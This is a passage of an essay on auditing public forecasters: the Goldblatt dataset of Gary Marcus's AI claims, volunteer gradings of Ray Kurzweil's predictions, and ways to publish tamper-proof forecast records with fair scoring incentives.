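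The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly AI panel includes AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven points. The test was too small for the exact score to mean much, but the forecast was clearly too low.

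The panel's later forecasts soon looked low too. In spring 2026, the median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes by the time the survey closed.

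Some of the largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Top forecasters were bolder, giving a 5% chance for 2026.

Not everyone erred in the same direction. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. *AI 2027* was also too fast on most measures, but too slow on revenue. It predicted that the leading AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

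A panel that keeps underestimating AI is an easy baseline for optimists to beat and a hard one for sceptics. An optimist who answered every capability question somewhat above the panel's median would have beaten it repeatedly just by correctly believing that progress would be fast. Adding an extrapolated trend as another baseline helps to show whether the optimist knew anything more than that.

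## Two published audits: Gary Marcus and Ray Kurzweil

Outsiders have graded hundreds of statements by Gary Marcus, the sceptic, and by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer who has predicted rapid progress in computing since the 1980s. Both sets of verdicts are public, so readers can check the grading as well as the forecasts.

### The Marcus claims dataset

In March 2026 Dave Goldblatt published a dataset of 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's newsletter posts, the earliest from May 2022. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* explains that Claude and ChatGPT analysed the claims separately, using the evidence available on 2 March 2026, and that a further step reconciled their results.

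Goldblatt gave more detail in a Hacker News discussion, which the website frontpage reproduces. Claude assessed each of the 2,218 claims using its own judgement, and the percentages Goldblatt quotes come from those verdicts. As a more cautious cross-check, ChatGPT compared 164 themes with documents from AI companies.

Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was "more right than wrong" on the claims that evidence could settle, but the results varied by subject. The evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble. Marcus did worst on claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall". According to Goldblatt, he made these more often as the evidence against them grew.

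#### Objections and replies

Many of the 2,218 claims are not forecasts. Two commenters quoted eight that the dataset marks as supported, none of which predicts anything. One is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Another is that nobody has convincingly explained how children learn language. The commenters picked these to make a point, so they don't show what share of the dataset is like this. Each record has a label for the type of claim, such as "descriptive" or "causal", and a field for its time horizon, though that field is empty in both of the complete records that one commenter copied. An auditor could use these labels to separate the dated forecasts from the other claims and calculate a hit rate for the forecasts alone.

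The dataset also stores no evidence for individual verdicts. For example, it marks as supported a February 2023 claim that "Level 2" self-driving, in which a person must supervise the car, could not handle real-world complexity. A commenter asked why, and suggested that the robotaxi company Waymo would disagree. Waymo was a poor counterexample, because its cars drive without supervision and are not Level 2, but it was fair to ask for a source. Goldblatt agreed that Claude had stored verdicts without reasons. For a different claim, that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and may cause deaths, Goldblatt pointed to investigations by the US road safety regulator, but the dataset does not include that evidence.

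A third objection is that every claim counts equally. One commenter argued that Marcus makes many small claims that even AI enthusiasts accept, such as that chatbots hallucinate, and uses them to support much larger and shakier claims about the industry's collapse. Another suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would count for less if it supported a false one. This would be hard to do fairly, because a true premise stays true even if the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Reporting each theme separately is simpler, and Goldblatt agreed that the overall accuracy was "a distraction". Even within a theme, claims that rest on one idea are not independent, so the 63 about a bubble amount to far fewer than 63 separate forecasts.

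One admirer of Marcus interpreted the data as showing that he was becoming more accurate each year. A critic replied that he had simply learned to criticise AI where most people already agreed. A rising hit rate fits both explanations, and only a baseline for each year's claims could distinguish between them.

Goldblatt admitted having no "clean answer" to the problem of language models judging claims about language models. If Marcus is right that they are unreliable, their verdicts on his claims are unreliable too. The cross-check has a different weakness, because AI companies' documents will rarely confirm a critic's complaints about the companies.

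Goldblatt replied that the overall pattern is informative even if single verdicts are open to dispute. That depends on which way the errors go. If Claude wrongly accepted 20% of the unsupported hallucination claims and wrongly rejected 20% of the supported ones, the true share s of supported claims satisfies 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.57, which gives 62%. If it wrongly accepted the same 20% but never wrongly rejected a claim, then s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.57, and the true share is only 46%. So we can't tell from the 57% figure whether most of the claims were right without measuring Claude's errors.

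People could measure them by grading a random sample of the claims. Goldblatt instead invited readers to report mistakes, and one refused, saying that checking was the auditor's job. Reports from volunteers would also be a biased sample, because people look hardest at verdicts they dislike. Goldblatt rightly accepted that the dataset was "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict". It is already useful as a searchable collection of what Marcus wrote.

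### Marcus's own scorecards

Adding the eight less confident forecasts to Marcus's sixteen out of seventeen for 2025 would give a hit rate between 64% (16 out of 25, if all eight failed) and 96% (24 out of 25, if all eight came true).

With verdicts on all 25, an auditor could check whether the high-confidence group came true more often than the others, and so whether Marcus knows which of his forecasts are safest. His scorecard lacks a baseline, but some of his later forecasts have one. Users of a betting site have written questions about his predictions for 2029, including one that driverless taxis will operate in fewer than half of the world's major cities, and the market prices show how likely other people thought each prediction was.

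An auditor should also ask Marcus for corrections and allow time to use them. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus recalls that Newton, a technology journalist, emailed him about a critical essay, received notes and published two hours later. Marcus thought the essay poorly considered but called some of it "dead-on".

### The bubble claims after the fall in AI shares

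Goldblatt's verdicts stop at 2 March 2026, when there had been no crash. Marcus had been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial "dud", and on 24 August 2026, in *Two ways it might all fall apart*, he still expected a collapse "sooner or later". He noted in *The markets dropped $2.5 trillion yesterday. What happens next?* that share prices fell steeply on 5 November. By 16 November, in *Game over, man?*, he wrote that it "pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble".

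This does not turn the 26 contradicted claims into hits. If Marcus predicted a crash by the end of 2025, the forecast was a miss in March and still is. If he gave no deadline, no outcome could have made the forecast a miss, so the lack of a crash by March could not contradict him and the fall in November can't make the forecast a hit. Some of the 63 claims may instead be that AI companies were overvalued at the time, and later prices are relevant to those. But once a forecast's clear deadline has passed, the verdict should not depend on when the auditor stops. If moving the cut-off from March to November changes many verdicts, the forecasts probably had no deadlines.

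Whether a crash has happened at all depends on the measure. The sample ledger's forecast required AI shares to fall by at least 30%. Marcus gives figures for three companies over the six months to 13 November in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, and Kiplinger's *Stocks Rally, Nvidia Rises as Markets Feel for a Bottom* gives the fall in the wider market during November:

| Shares | Period | Fall | At least 30%? |
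|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | Six months | 54% | Yes |
| Oracle | Six months | 35% | Yes |
| Nvidia | Six months | 29% | No |
| S&P 500 index | November | 3.1% | No |

Marcus chose the three companies to illustrate a slump, so they are not a fair sample of AI shares. An auditor would need an index of AI companies chosen before the slump.

The S&P 500 had its worst November since 2008, but on 1 December it rose to 7,404, and Kiplinger quoted an analyst who saw growing evidence that the market had reached its lowest point. Three days later the index closed at 7,297. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), Nvidia fell 7.81% that day and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years.

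Marcus was right about some of the weaknesses. In 2023 he argued that AI companies were all using similar methods, so OpenAI would lose its lead, competition would push prices down and profits would be hard to make. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that investors now doubt whether AI can earn enough to justify what companies have spent on chips and data centres.

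But he did not foresee what set off the fall. Marcus attributes much of it to the midterm elections and to a scandal about Jensen Huang, whom investigators were questioning over how advanced Nvidia chips had reached China. On 9 November Marcus (2026) introduced a post about the scandal with "None of this was on my bingo card." He also admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected".

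His most specific success concerns Oracle. In September 2025 he called the excitement about its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble", and by 16 November 2026 Oracle's shares had fallen by about 61%. This was a dated judgement about a particular company, so it is better evidence than a general warning. To know how much better, an auditor would have to check every company Marcus had called overvalued, including those whose shares rose.

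### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", for a hit rate of 86%, or 78% without the second group. *Assessing Kurzweil* also mentions another of his counts, 102 out of 108, or 94%.

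Luu quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who described the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's" and called 86% a "stunning" accuracy rate. But the 86% was Kurzweil's own assessment of his forecasts for a single year. Diamandis had a reason to be generous, since he and Kurzweil had founded Singularity University together to teach people about accelerating technology.

Diamandis said "essentially correct" meant off by a year or two. That is a small error in a ten-year forecast, but Kurzweil has stressed timing. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he began studying the pace of technological change because he noticed that technology companies often fail because they release a product at the wrong time.

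#### The volunteer gradings

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent grading. Armstrong first graded ten predictions chosen at random, then split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers. As *Assessing Kurzweil* explains, 18 people came forward from the forums LessWrong and Reddit, and nine took part. Each worked through the statements in a different random order. They marked them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works, did a separate grading. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, gives these results:

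| Judge | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, ten predictions | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% | 13% |

The random order was a good precaution because most volunteers graded only some of the statements. If they had all started at the beginning, the later statements would have had few judges. One person, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172. Giving each of the nine volunteers equal weight, so that the busiest did not dominate, hardly changed the result.

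#### Why the gradings differ

Armstrong and Kurzweil divided the text differently, which could affect the hit rate. If a prediction fails and three others depend on it, Kurzweil might count one miss where Armstrong counts four. But most of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% must come from the verdicts. Suppose each of Kurzweil's 127 successes corresponds to at least one of Armstrong's 172 statements, and all the other statements failed. The share of successes would still be 127 ÷ 172, or 74%, so the division of the text accounts for at most about 13 of the 44 percentage points.

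Splitting a prediction into separate statements could also raise Kurzweil's score. In the book, he predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, a hit rate of 50%. But anyone in 1999 could have predicted that local roads would stay the same.

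A reader of Armstrong's results suggested several reasons why Kurzweil and the judges reached different verdicts. Kurzweil may have written unclearly, so the judges graded something he didn't mean. The judges may not have known how far some technologies had spread, or Kurzweil may have overestimated it. They may also have understood words differently. When Kurzweil wrote that something "is" the case, he could have meant always, usually or at least once. Another reader thought Kurzweil used "typical" for things most people would only call common.

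These explanations can be tested. The first reader proposed showing the judges Kurzweil's reasons for counting a prediction as correct, then seeing how often they changed their minds. An auditor could also reverse the meaning of each prediction for half the judges, for example by saying that a technology would *not* be widespread. If the shares of judges who accepted the original and the reversed version added up to much more than 100%, the wording would be loose enough to fit either outcome.

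Kurzweil defended his 2010 grading after the Forbes writer Alex Knapp criticised the predictions. He pointed out that there was no Wikipedia and no social networks when he wrote them, and said that people had thought self-driving cars were "centuries away". This is a good argument for giving him credit for difficulty, but it doesn't make a prediction true if self-driving cars were not in general use by 2009. The proper way to reward difficulty is to compare him with somebody who answered the same questions in 1999.

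Nobody has published that comparison. Armstrong wrote that even a 30% hit rate was much better than chance, but called this a "subjective impression" when readers asked what chance would have scored. Some of Kurzweil's predictions were bold, such as one that spare computing power on the internet would form virtual supercomputers. Others were closer to "no change", such as one that wars between nations would be rare, which they already were in 1999. One reader remembered owning the book in high school and writing in its margins whether each prediction seemed right. If that copy still exists, it contains the kind of rival forecast that the audit lacks, though from only one person.

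### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, this time with 105 statements. Volunteers again received the statements in random order and graded them on the five-point scale. Armstrong told them to judge the world as it was in 2019, so that the pandemic would not affect the results. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned verdicts, and 24 of those graded every statement. One of the 34 was Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*.

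Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions did much worse than his ten-year ones. Holden Karnofsky, who cites both gradings in the study of futurists described earlier, reports that 52% of the twenty-year predictions were judged plainly false. False and weakly false verdicts outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one.

A reader who had graded the earlier predictions noted that Kurzweil tended to overestimate change in computer hardware and biology but was much better on software. Kurzweil wrongly expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, but he also expected wide use of neural networks, and live captions and machine translation in everyday conversation. Several of these software predictions came true only in the few years before 2019, so an audit in 2015 would have marked them as failing.

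### Dan Luu's review of futurists

Luu gave Kurzweil a much lower score, 7%. Diamandis had supported the 86% figure with a list of predictions on Wikipedia, so Luu graded an archived copy of that list. The two percentages therefore describe different sets of predictions. The Wikipedia editors' list probably has a larger share of startling predictions, and a smaller share of statements about conventional roads, than the full book does.

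Luu's 2022 review covered eight people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. Only three had made enough clear predictions to receive an accuracy rate: 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Kurzweil and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. The other five's predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future to score.

For comparison, Luu added several people remembered for being right. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Luu admits that choosing them from memory introduces bias. Caplan reached 100% mostly by making conservative predictions and betting against people who made rash ones, so always predicting no change might have done nearly as well.

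Luu blames the poor results on applying big ideas to everything, which resembles Tetlock's criticism of hedgehogs. Kurzweil assumed that almost every kind of technology would improve exponentially, and he tended to "round up" the evidence. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year. The real increase was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The more accurate forecasters Luu studied knew their subjects in depth and had usually learned from earlier mistakes.

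Prejudice against technological optimism probably doesn't explain the low score Luu gave. Luu later criticised a sceptic, Ed Zitron, in another audit, and mentioned there having argued in 2015 that people underestimated AI's ability to replace workers. Karnofsky assessed a different group, three science fiction writers, and judged their record "fine", but conceded on Cold Takes that there is "no clear quantitative benchmark" for what counts as fine or bad. Without a baseline, the two reviewers can disagree about how good futurists are even when they agree about which predictions came true.

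### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029

Kurzweil has long predicted that AI will match human intelligence by 2029. He puts the "Singularity", when he expects people to merge with far more powerful machines, in 2045. Luu quotes a headline that gives 2029 as Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. An auditor who used that date would mark the prediction wrong sixteen years too early.

With three years left, Kurzweil's forecast about human-level AI looks much stronger than it did in 1999. AI has settled a Millennium Prize problem, and half of the people in the AI Digest survey expected human-level AI by 2030. The verdict may still depend on what "human-level" includes. Kurzweil accepted a more precise version in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, in which judges hold written conversations and try to tell the computer from real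 people. They agreed on detailed rules in advance, which an auditor can use.

His forecast about lifespans looks worse. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medical progress would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, so the event was 13 years away instead of ten. Reaching it would also require life expectancy to rise more than three times as fast as the worldwide rate that Luu gives for 2001. Both forecasts should stay open until the end of 2029, but the first looking good is not a reason to trust the second, because Kurzweil's record on biology is weaker.

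### How well the audits followed the procedure

| Step | Marcus dataset | Armstrong's gradings of Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Collect every forecast | Covers one newsletter, but mixes forecasts with descriptions | Cover one book's predictions for 2009 and 2019 |
| Write resolution criteria | None for individual claims | Clear deadlines, but no thresholds for words such as "common" |
| Record the outcome | A model's verdict, without its evidence | Separate verdicts from several people, who knew whose predictions they were |
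| Score the probabilities | No | No, since the book states its predictions flatly |
| Mark contradictions | No | No |
| Compare with a baseline | No | No |
| Publish the whole record | Yes | Yes |

Armstrong's gradings are the stronger of the two, mainly because the predictions had deadlines and several people judged them. They are good evidence that Kurzweil's own 86% is far too high and that his forecasts became less accurate as they reached further ahead. But they don't show that he was a bad forecaster, because getting 42% of bold ten-year predictions right might be excellent if well-informed people in 1999 would have given most of them a 10% chance.

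The Marcus dataset supports the narrower conclusion that he was often right about the flaws in current AI systems but much less reliable when he said that progress had stalled. The published percentages don't measure how accurately he predicts, because they combine descriptions with forecasts. His yearly lists are a better place to start, because they contain definite forecasts for a known period. Adding the eight missing forecasts from 2025 and comparing all 25 with a rule that always predicts "no change" would take an afternoon and be a better test of his skill than grading another two thousand sentences from the newsletter.

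## Publishing a record that includes the failures

The audits of Marcus and Kurzweil took so much work because outsiders had to find the forecasts in newsletters and a book, then decide what they meant. Forecasters can save outsiders this work by publishing each forecast in a checkable form on the day they make it and adding the verdict later. An outlet that employs forecasters should do the same for all of them and link each new column to its author's record.

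### What an entry contains

This is how the first call in the sample ledger would look. The details are invented, like the rest of the ledger.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 1 of 10 for the year |
| Exact wording | "AI shares will end the year at least 30% lower" |
| Date and place | 2 January, in the pundit's newsletter, with a link and an archived copy |
| Probability | 80% |
| Deadline | Close of trading on the last trading day of the year |
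| Resolution criteria | True if a named index of AI companies closes at least 30% below its last close of the previous year |
| Baseline | 15%, written down the same day |
| Related forecasts | Contradicts forecast 2, a rise in AI shares (70%) |
| Revisions | None |
| Verdict | False |
| Evidence | The index rose from 1,000 to 1,090; archived copy of the closing prices |
| Squared error | 0.64 (baseline 0.0225) |

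The pundit fills in everything down to the related forecasts before the outcome is known. If they later change their mind, they add a dated line under "Revisions" and leave the old probability in place.

The totals should appear above the entries, where readers will see them first. For this pundit, they would be ten forecasts, with six hits, four misses and none still open, and a Brier score of 0.237, compared with 0.070 for the baseline.

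Readers must be able to see all this without paying. *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026), from the geopolitical analysis company Stratfor, calls a transparent record of accuracy "essential", but only subscribers can read the grades.

### Protecting the record from later editing

A forecaster who controls a website can change both the text of a prediction and its date. The simplest protection is a copy that somebody else holds, such as one in the Internet Archive. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets also record when each user made a forecast.

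Some forecasters want to prove when they made a forecast without revealing it yet. The LessWrong post *Is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions* notes that many people claim to have ideas for building AGI but consider them too dangerous to publish. One commenter suggested mailing yourself a sealed letter, so that the postmark would prove the date. This is weak evidence, because anyone can mail an empty, unsealed envelope and fill it later.

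A cryptographic hash works better. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts that share one. To seal forecast 1, the pundit would:

1. Write out the whole forecast, including the probability, deadline and criteria.
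2. Add a random string of, say, 20 letters and digits.
3. Run the combined text through a hash function such as SHA-256, which returns 64 characters.
4. Publish those 64 characters somewhere that records the date and that the pundit can't edit, and keep the original text.
5. Publish the text and the random string after the deadline.

Anyone can then run the published text through SHA-256. If the result matches the 64 characters from January, the pundit had written those exact words by then.

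The random string keeps readers from guessing the forecast. Without it, a reader could write out 50 likely forecasts, pair each with every whole percentage from 1 to 99, and hash all 4,950 versions in less than a second to see whether one matched. Twenty random letters and digits have about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, far too many to try.

The choice of hash function matters too. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published a single hash in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007) and promised to release the matching document, naming the winner, after the vote. They had prepared documents naming different candidates, all with the same hash, which was possible because they used MD5, an older function with known flaws. In *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president* (2007), the email announcing the stunt, de Weger added that they could give any two Windows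 programs the same MD5 hash.

#### Sealing every answer and opening one

Even with a perfect hash function, a pundit has a simpler way to cheat. The pundit could write out all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, seal each set separately, and post the hashes from different accounts. One set is certain to be right on all ten questions, and a year later the pundit opens that one and ignores the other 1,023. This is the same method as the mailing fraud, except that the pundit pays no postage and nobody receives a wrong prediction to complain about.

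A hash proves that a forecast existed but, like the Twitter posts that Lumley discussed, can't prove that the forecaster made no others. In *Predic-tweet*, shabda describes this problem and proposes a solution. The forecaster publishes the hash with an encrypted copy of the forecast. Any two of three parties can unlock the copy: the forecaster, a notary, and an "oracle" that publishes its keys automatically after a fixed delay. Once the oracle has published its key, the notary can reveal the forecast even if the forecaster doesn't want it revealed. The forecaster can still keep it secret by persuading the notary not to unlock it.

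*Sealed Predictions*, by the pseudonymous George, describes a website with a simpler arrangement. Users choose a date on which the site will reveal their forecast, and they cannot delete it before or after. George banned deletion to stop people from posting many similar claims and removing the wrong ones. Users have to trust George, who could decrypt their forecasts early.

Neither method stops one person from using several accounts. The forecaster can do most to remove suspicion by announcing in advance how many forecasts are sealed and where, and by agreeing to count any left unopened as misses. Sealing the whole year's list as one numbered document is better still, because the forecaster then can't reveal one forecast without revealing the rest.

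Most pundits don't need any of this, since they have no reason to hide their forecasts. Publishing a forecast openly also lets readers complain about a vague deadline while the forecaster can still fix it.

### How investment firms report closed accounts

For decades, investment firms have had rules against showing only their successes. The CFA Institute, a professional association, publishes a voluntary code for how firms report their results to prospective clients. The current edition, *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), took effect in January 2020. Firms that adopt the code must group accounts that follow the same strategy into a "composite" and report the results of the whole group, next to those of a suitable benchmark if there is one.

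Under the code's rule on closed accounts, a firm that loses a client must leave that client's results in the composite's history, through the final complete period in which it managed the money. Suppose a firm runs three accounts of equal size. In one year, two gain 10% and the third loses 14%, so the composite gains 2%. If the losing client leaves the next January, the firm must still report 2% for the earlier year, although both remaining accounts gained 10%.

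Several other rules would suit forecasters just as well:

| Rule for investment firms | Equivalent for forecasters |
|---|---|
| Every fee-paying account that the firm controls for a single client belongs to at least one composite | Every forecast is on the list |
| A new definition of a composite does not apply to past results | New criteria apply only to new forecasts |
| Firms may not join real results to theoretical earlier ones | "I would have predicted that" does not count |
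| The whole firm must comply, and it may not claim to comply "except for" some rule | The record covers every subject, including the embarrassing ones |
| Firms may not choose which prospective clients receive a report | Critics see the same record as admirers |

The code has gaps. Earlier editions required firms to put every fee-paying portfolio they controlled in a composite. CFA Institute's *Ten Takeaways from the GIPS Standards Conference* (2020) explains that pooled funds, which have many investors, now have to be in a composite only if they fit its definition. Firms must keep closed composites on their published list for at least five years, but they can drop closed pooled funds immediately, so a company can remove incubated mutual funds that failed. The code recommends outside verification but doesn't require it. Even so, it shows that an industry can define "everything counts" in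 enough detail for an outsider to check.

### Prizes that reward exaggeration

A complete record won't help much if the forecaster has a reason to misstate the probabilities in it. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who wants a good average score does best by reporting the probabilities they believe. In a contest that rewards only the best score, the forecaster's aim is to finish first instead.

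*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one question. Suppose Ann thinks an event is 80% likely, Ben thinks it is 90% likely, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both report honestly, Ben wins when the event happens and Ann wins when it doesn't, so Ann thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she announces 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she considers 80% likely. This quadruples her chance of the prize but worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.16 to 0.1825.

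Real contestants do reason this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data science site Kaggle. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

#### Paying by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its single winner by a fixed rule can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. Their remedy is to hold a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With two contestants, Ann's chance of winning is

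½ + ½ × (Ben's squared error − Ann's squared error)

If Ann honestly says 80%, her chance of winning is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't, which averages 50.5% when weighted by her own estimate. If she says 95%, the average falls to 49.4%. Honesty is now the better choice, but the winner of a single question is still picked almost at random.

With many questions, the organisers can hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. This version guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change anyone's forecast on another, and with questions about AI it often would.

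#### Flaws in the scoring of real contests

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) measured the incentive to distort answers by simulating a contest between a perfect forecaster and 30 other players, with five questions about quantities. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The benefit of distorting a single answer was much smaller once a contest had about ten questions, so adding questions is an easy partial remedy.

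They also found problems that don't depend on prizes. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. A pundit who wants a good average therefore has a reason to avoid these questions.

The distortion from closing a question early, described earlier for a bankruptcy forecast, existed on real platforms, including Good Judgment Open. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event that has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks and otherwise won't happen during the year. Under the platform's rule, a forecaster who believed the chance was 10% could expect the best score by announcing 74%.

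Distant deadlines create a similar temptation. One highly ranked contestant explained a forecast about antitrust lawsuits by writing that a "yes" would earn a lot of points soon, while a "no" could come only in five years, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". A pundit who predicts a breakthrough by 2031 has much the same incentive.

### What bets add

Two people who bet must agree on terms, and the loser must pay. The stakes also set a minimum for how likely each of them can honestly think they are to win. Someone who stakes s to win w gains on average only if the chance of winning is greater than s ÷ (s + w). Staking $100 to win $100 makes sense only if that chance is above 50%, and staking $400 to win $100 only if it is above 80%.

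In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would be able to follow complicated instructions within three years. They chose five descriptions, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The best available model would produce ten images for each description, and Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, at least one image was correct in every detail.

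Three months later, in September 2022, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen model had already won the bet. Readers objected that details were wrong, a team of professional evaluators agreed with them, and Alexander went back to waiting. In 2025 the bet's judge ruled that he had won. Without written terms, the 2022 announcement would probably have been recorded as a prediction that came true early.

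The bet shows that Alexander thought success was more likely than not, but not whether he would have said 55% or 95%. It is also a single forecast. People bet only when they disagree, can settle on terms and like their chances, so someone's bets are not a fair sample of their forecasts. Bets belong in the record, marked with the stake and the odds.

### Correcting a published scorecard

Publishing a record also exposes mistakes in the scoring. WorldMonitor, a website that tracks world events, produces automated forecasts about conflicts, markets and other subjects. In July 2026, its founder published *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026), which reports a Brier score of 0.202 on 32 scored forecasts. It also discloses that the site had discarded 92 of 124 finished forecasts because their criteria were too vague to judge, and that a prediction market did better on the three questions for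 which it had also given a price.

Habib compared the score of 0.202 with 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time. The published table allowed a harder comparison, because it showed that only five of the 32 events had happened. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.15.

On 7 October a notice at the top of the scorecard withdrew the figures. An audit had found that the software recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some using a later probability instead of the one first published. The July text included a promise that forecasts would keep their original probabilities "forever". That sentence is still there, followed by a note that the software did not always do this.

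WorldMonitor now withholds its scores until it has at least 30 separate forecasts, including at least five that came true and five that didn't. Repeated forecasts count once. The July figures would only just have met this standard, even if none of the forecasts were duplicates. The site's best results in July were on cybersecurity, with a Brier score of 0.111, but it has since stopped publishing forecasts on that subject until it has a way to check whether they came true.

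WorldMonitor lost its headline number because of the correction, but readers can see what the site first reported, what was wrong with it and what has to happen before scores return. Smaller errors should be disclosed too. The contest platform HeroX told competitors that its software had left the first day's forecast out of their Brier scores, then recalculated the rankings, although the error had generally changed scores by 0.01 or less. The investment code goes further, requiring firms to send a corrected report to every current client who received one with a material error.

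### Whether full records would silence experts

Some experts might stop making forecasts if all their misses stayed public. Redwood Research had this reasonable worry about criticising Dario Amodei. A researcher who gives a surprising event a 30% chance is useful to the public, but may get only mockery if the event doesn't happen.

There is little direct evidence on how many would stop. Investment firms offer a partial comparison, because they join the CFA Institute's code voluntarily and have a lot to lose from showing bad results. Shashoua (2026) reports that more than 1,600 organisations claim to comply, including the 25 largest asset managers, though sizable parts of the industry do not. But large clients often insist that firms comply, and nobody yet insists that pundits publish a full record. The experts in Philip Tetlock's study let him score their forecasts, but he promised them anonymity.

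Competition seems to discourage people from explaining their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the ten top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster said they commented less, especially in contests with prize money, after realising it was better not to share. This is a reason to avoid large prizes for first place, but it isn't an argument against publishing records.

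A published record can protect honest experts if each entry shows the stated probability and the baseline. Readers can then see that giving an event a 30% chance was not a blunder just because the event didn't happen, and that a bold forecast beat the baseline. An outlet can avoid singling anyone out by publishing records for all its commentators. Some people will still prefer to say nothing definite, and their readers will lose some interesting guesses. But commentators who will forecast only if nobody counts their misses can't expect readers to be impressed by their hits.
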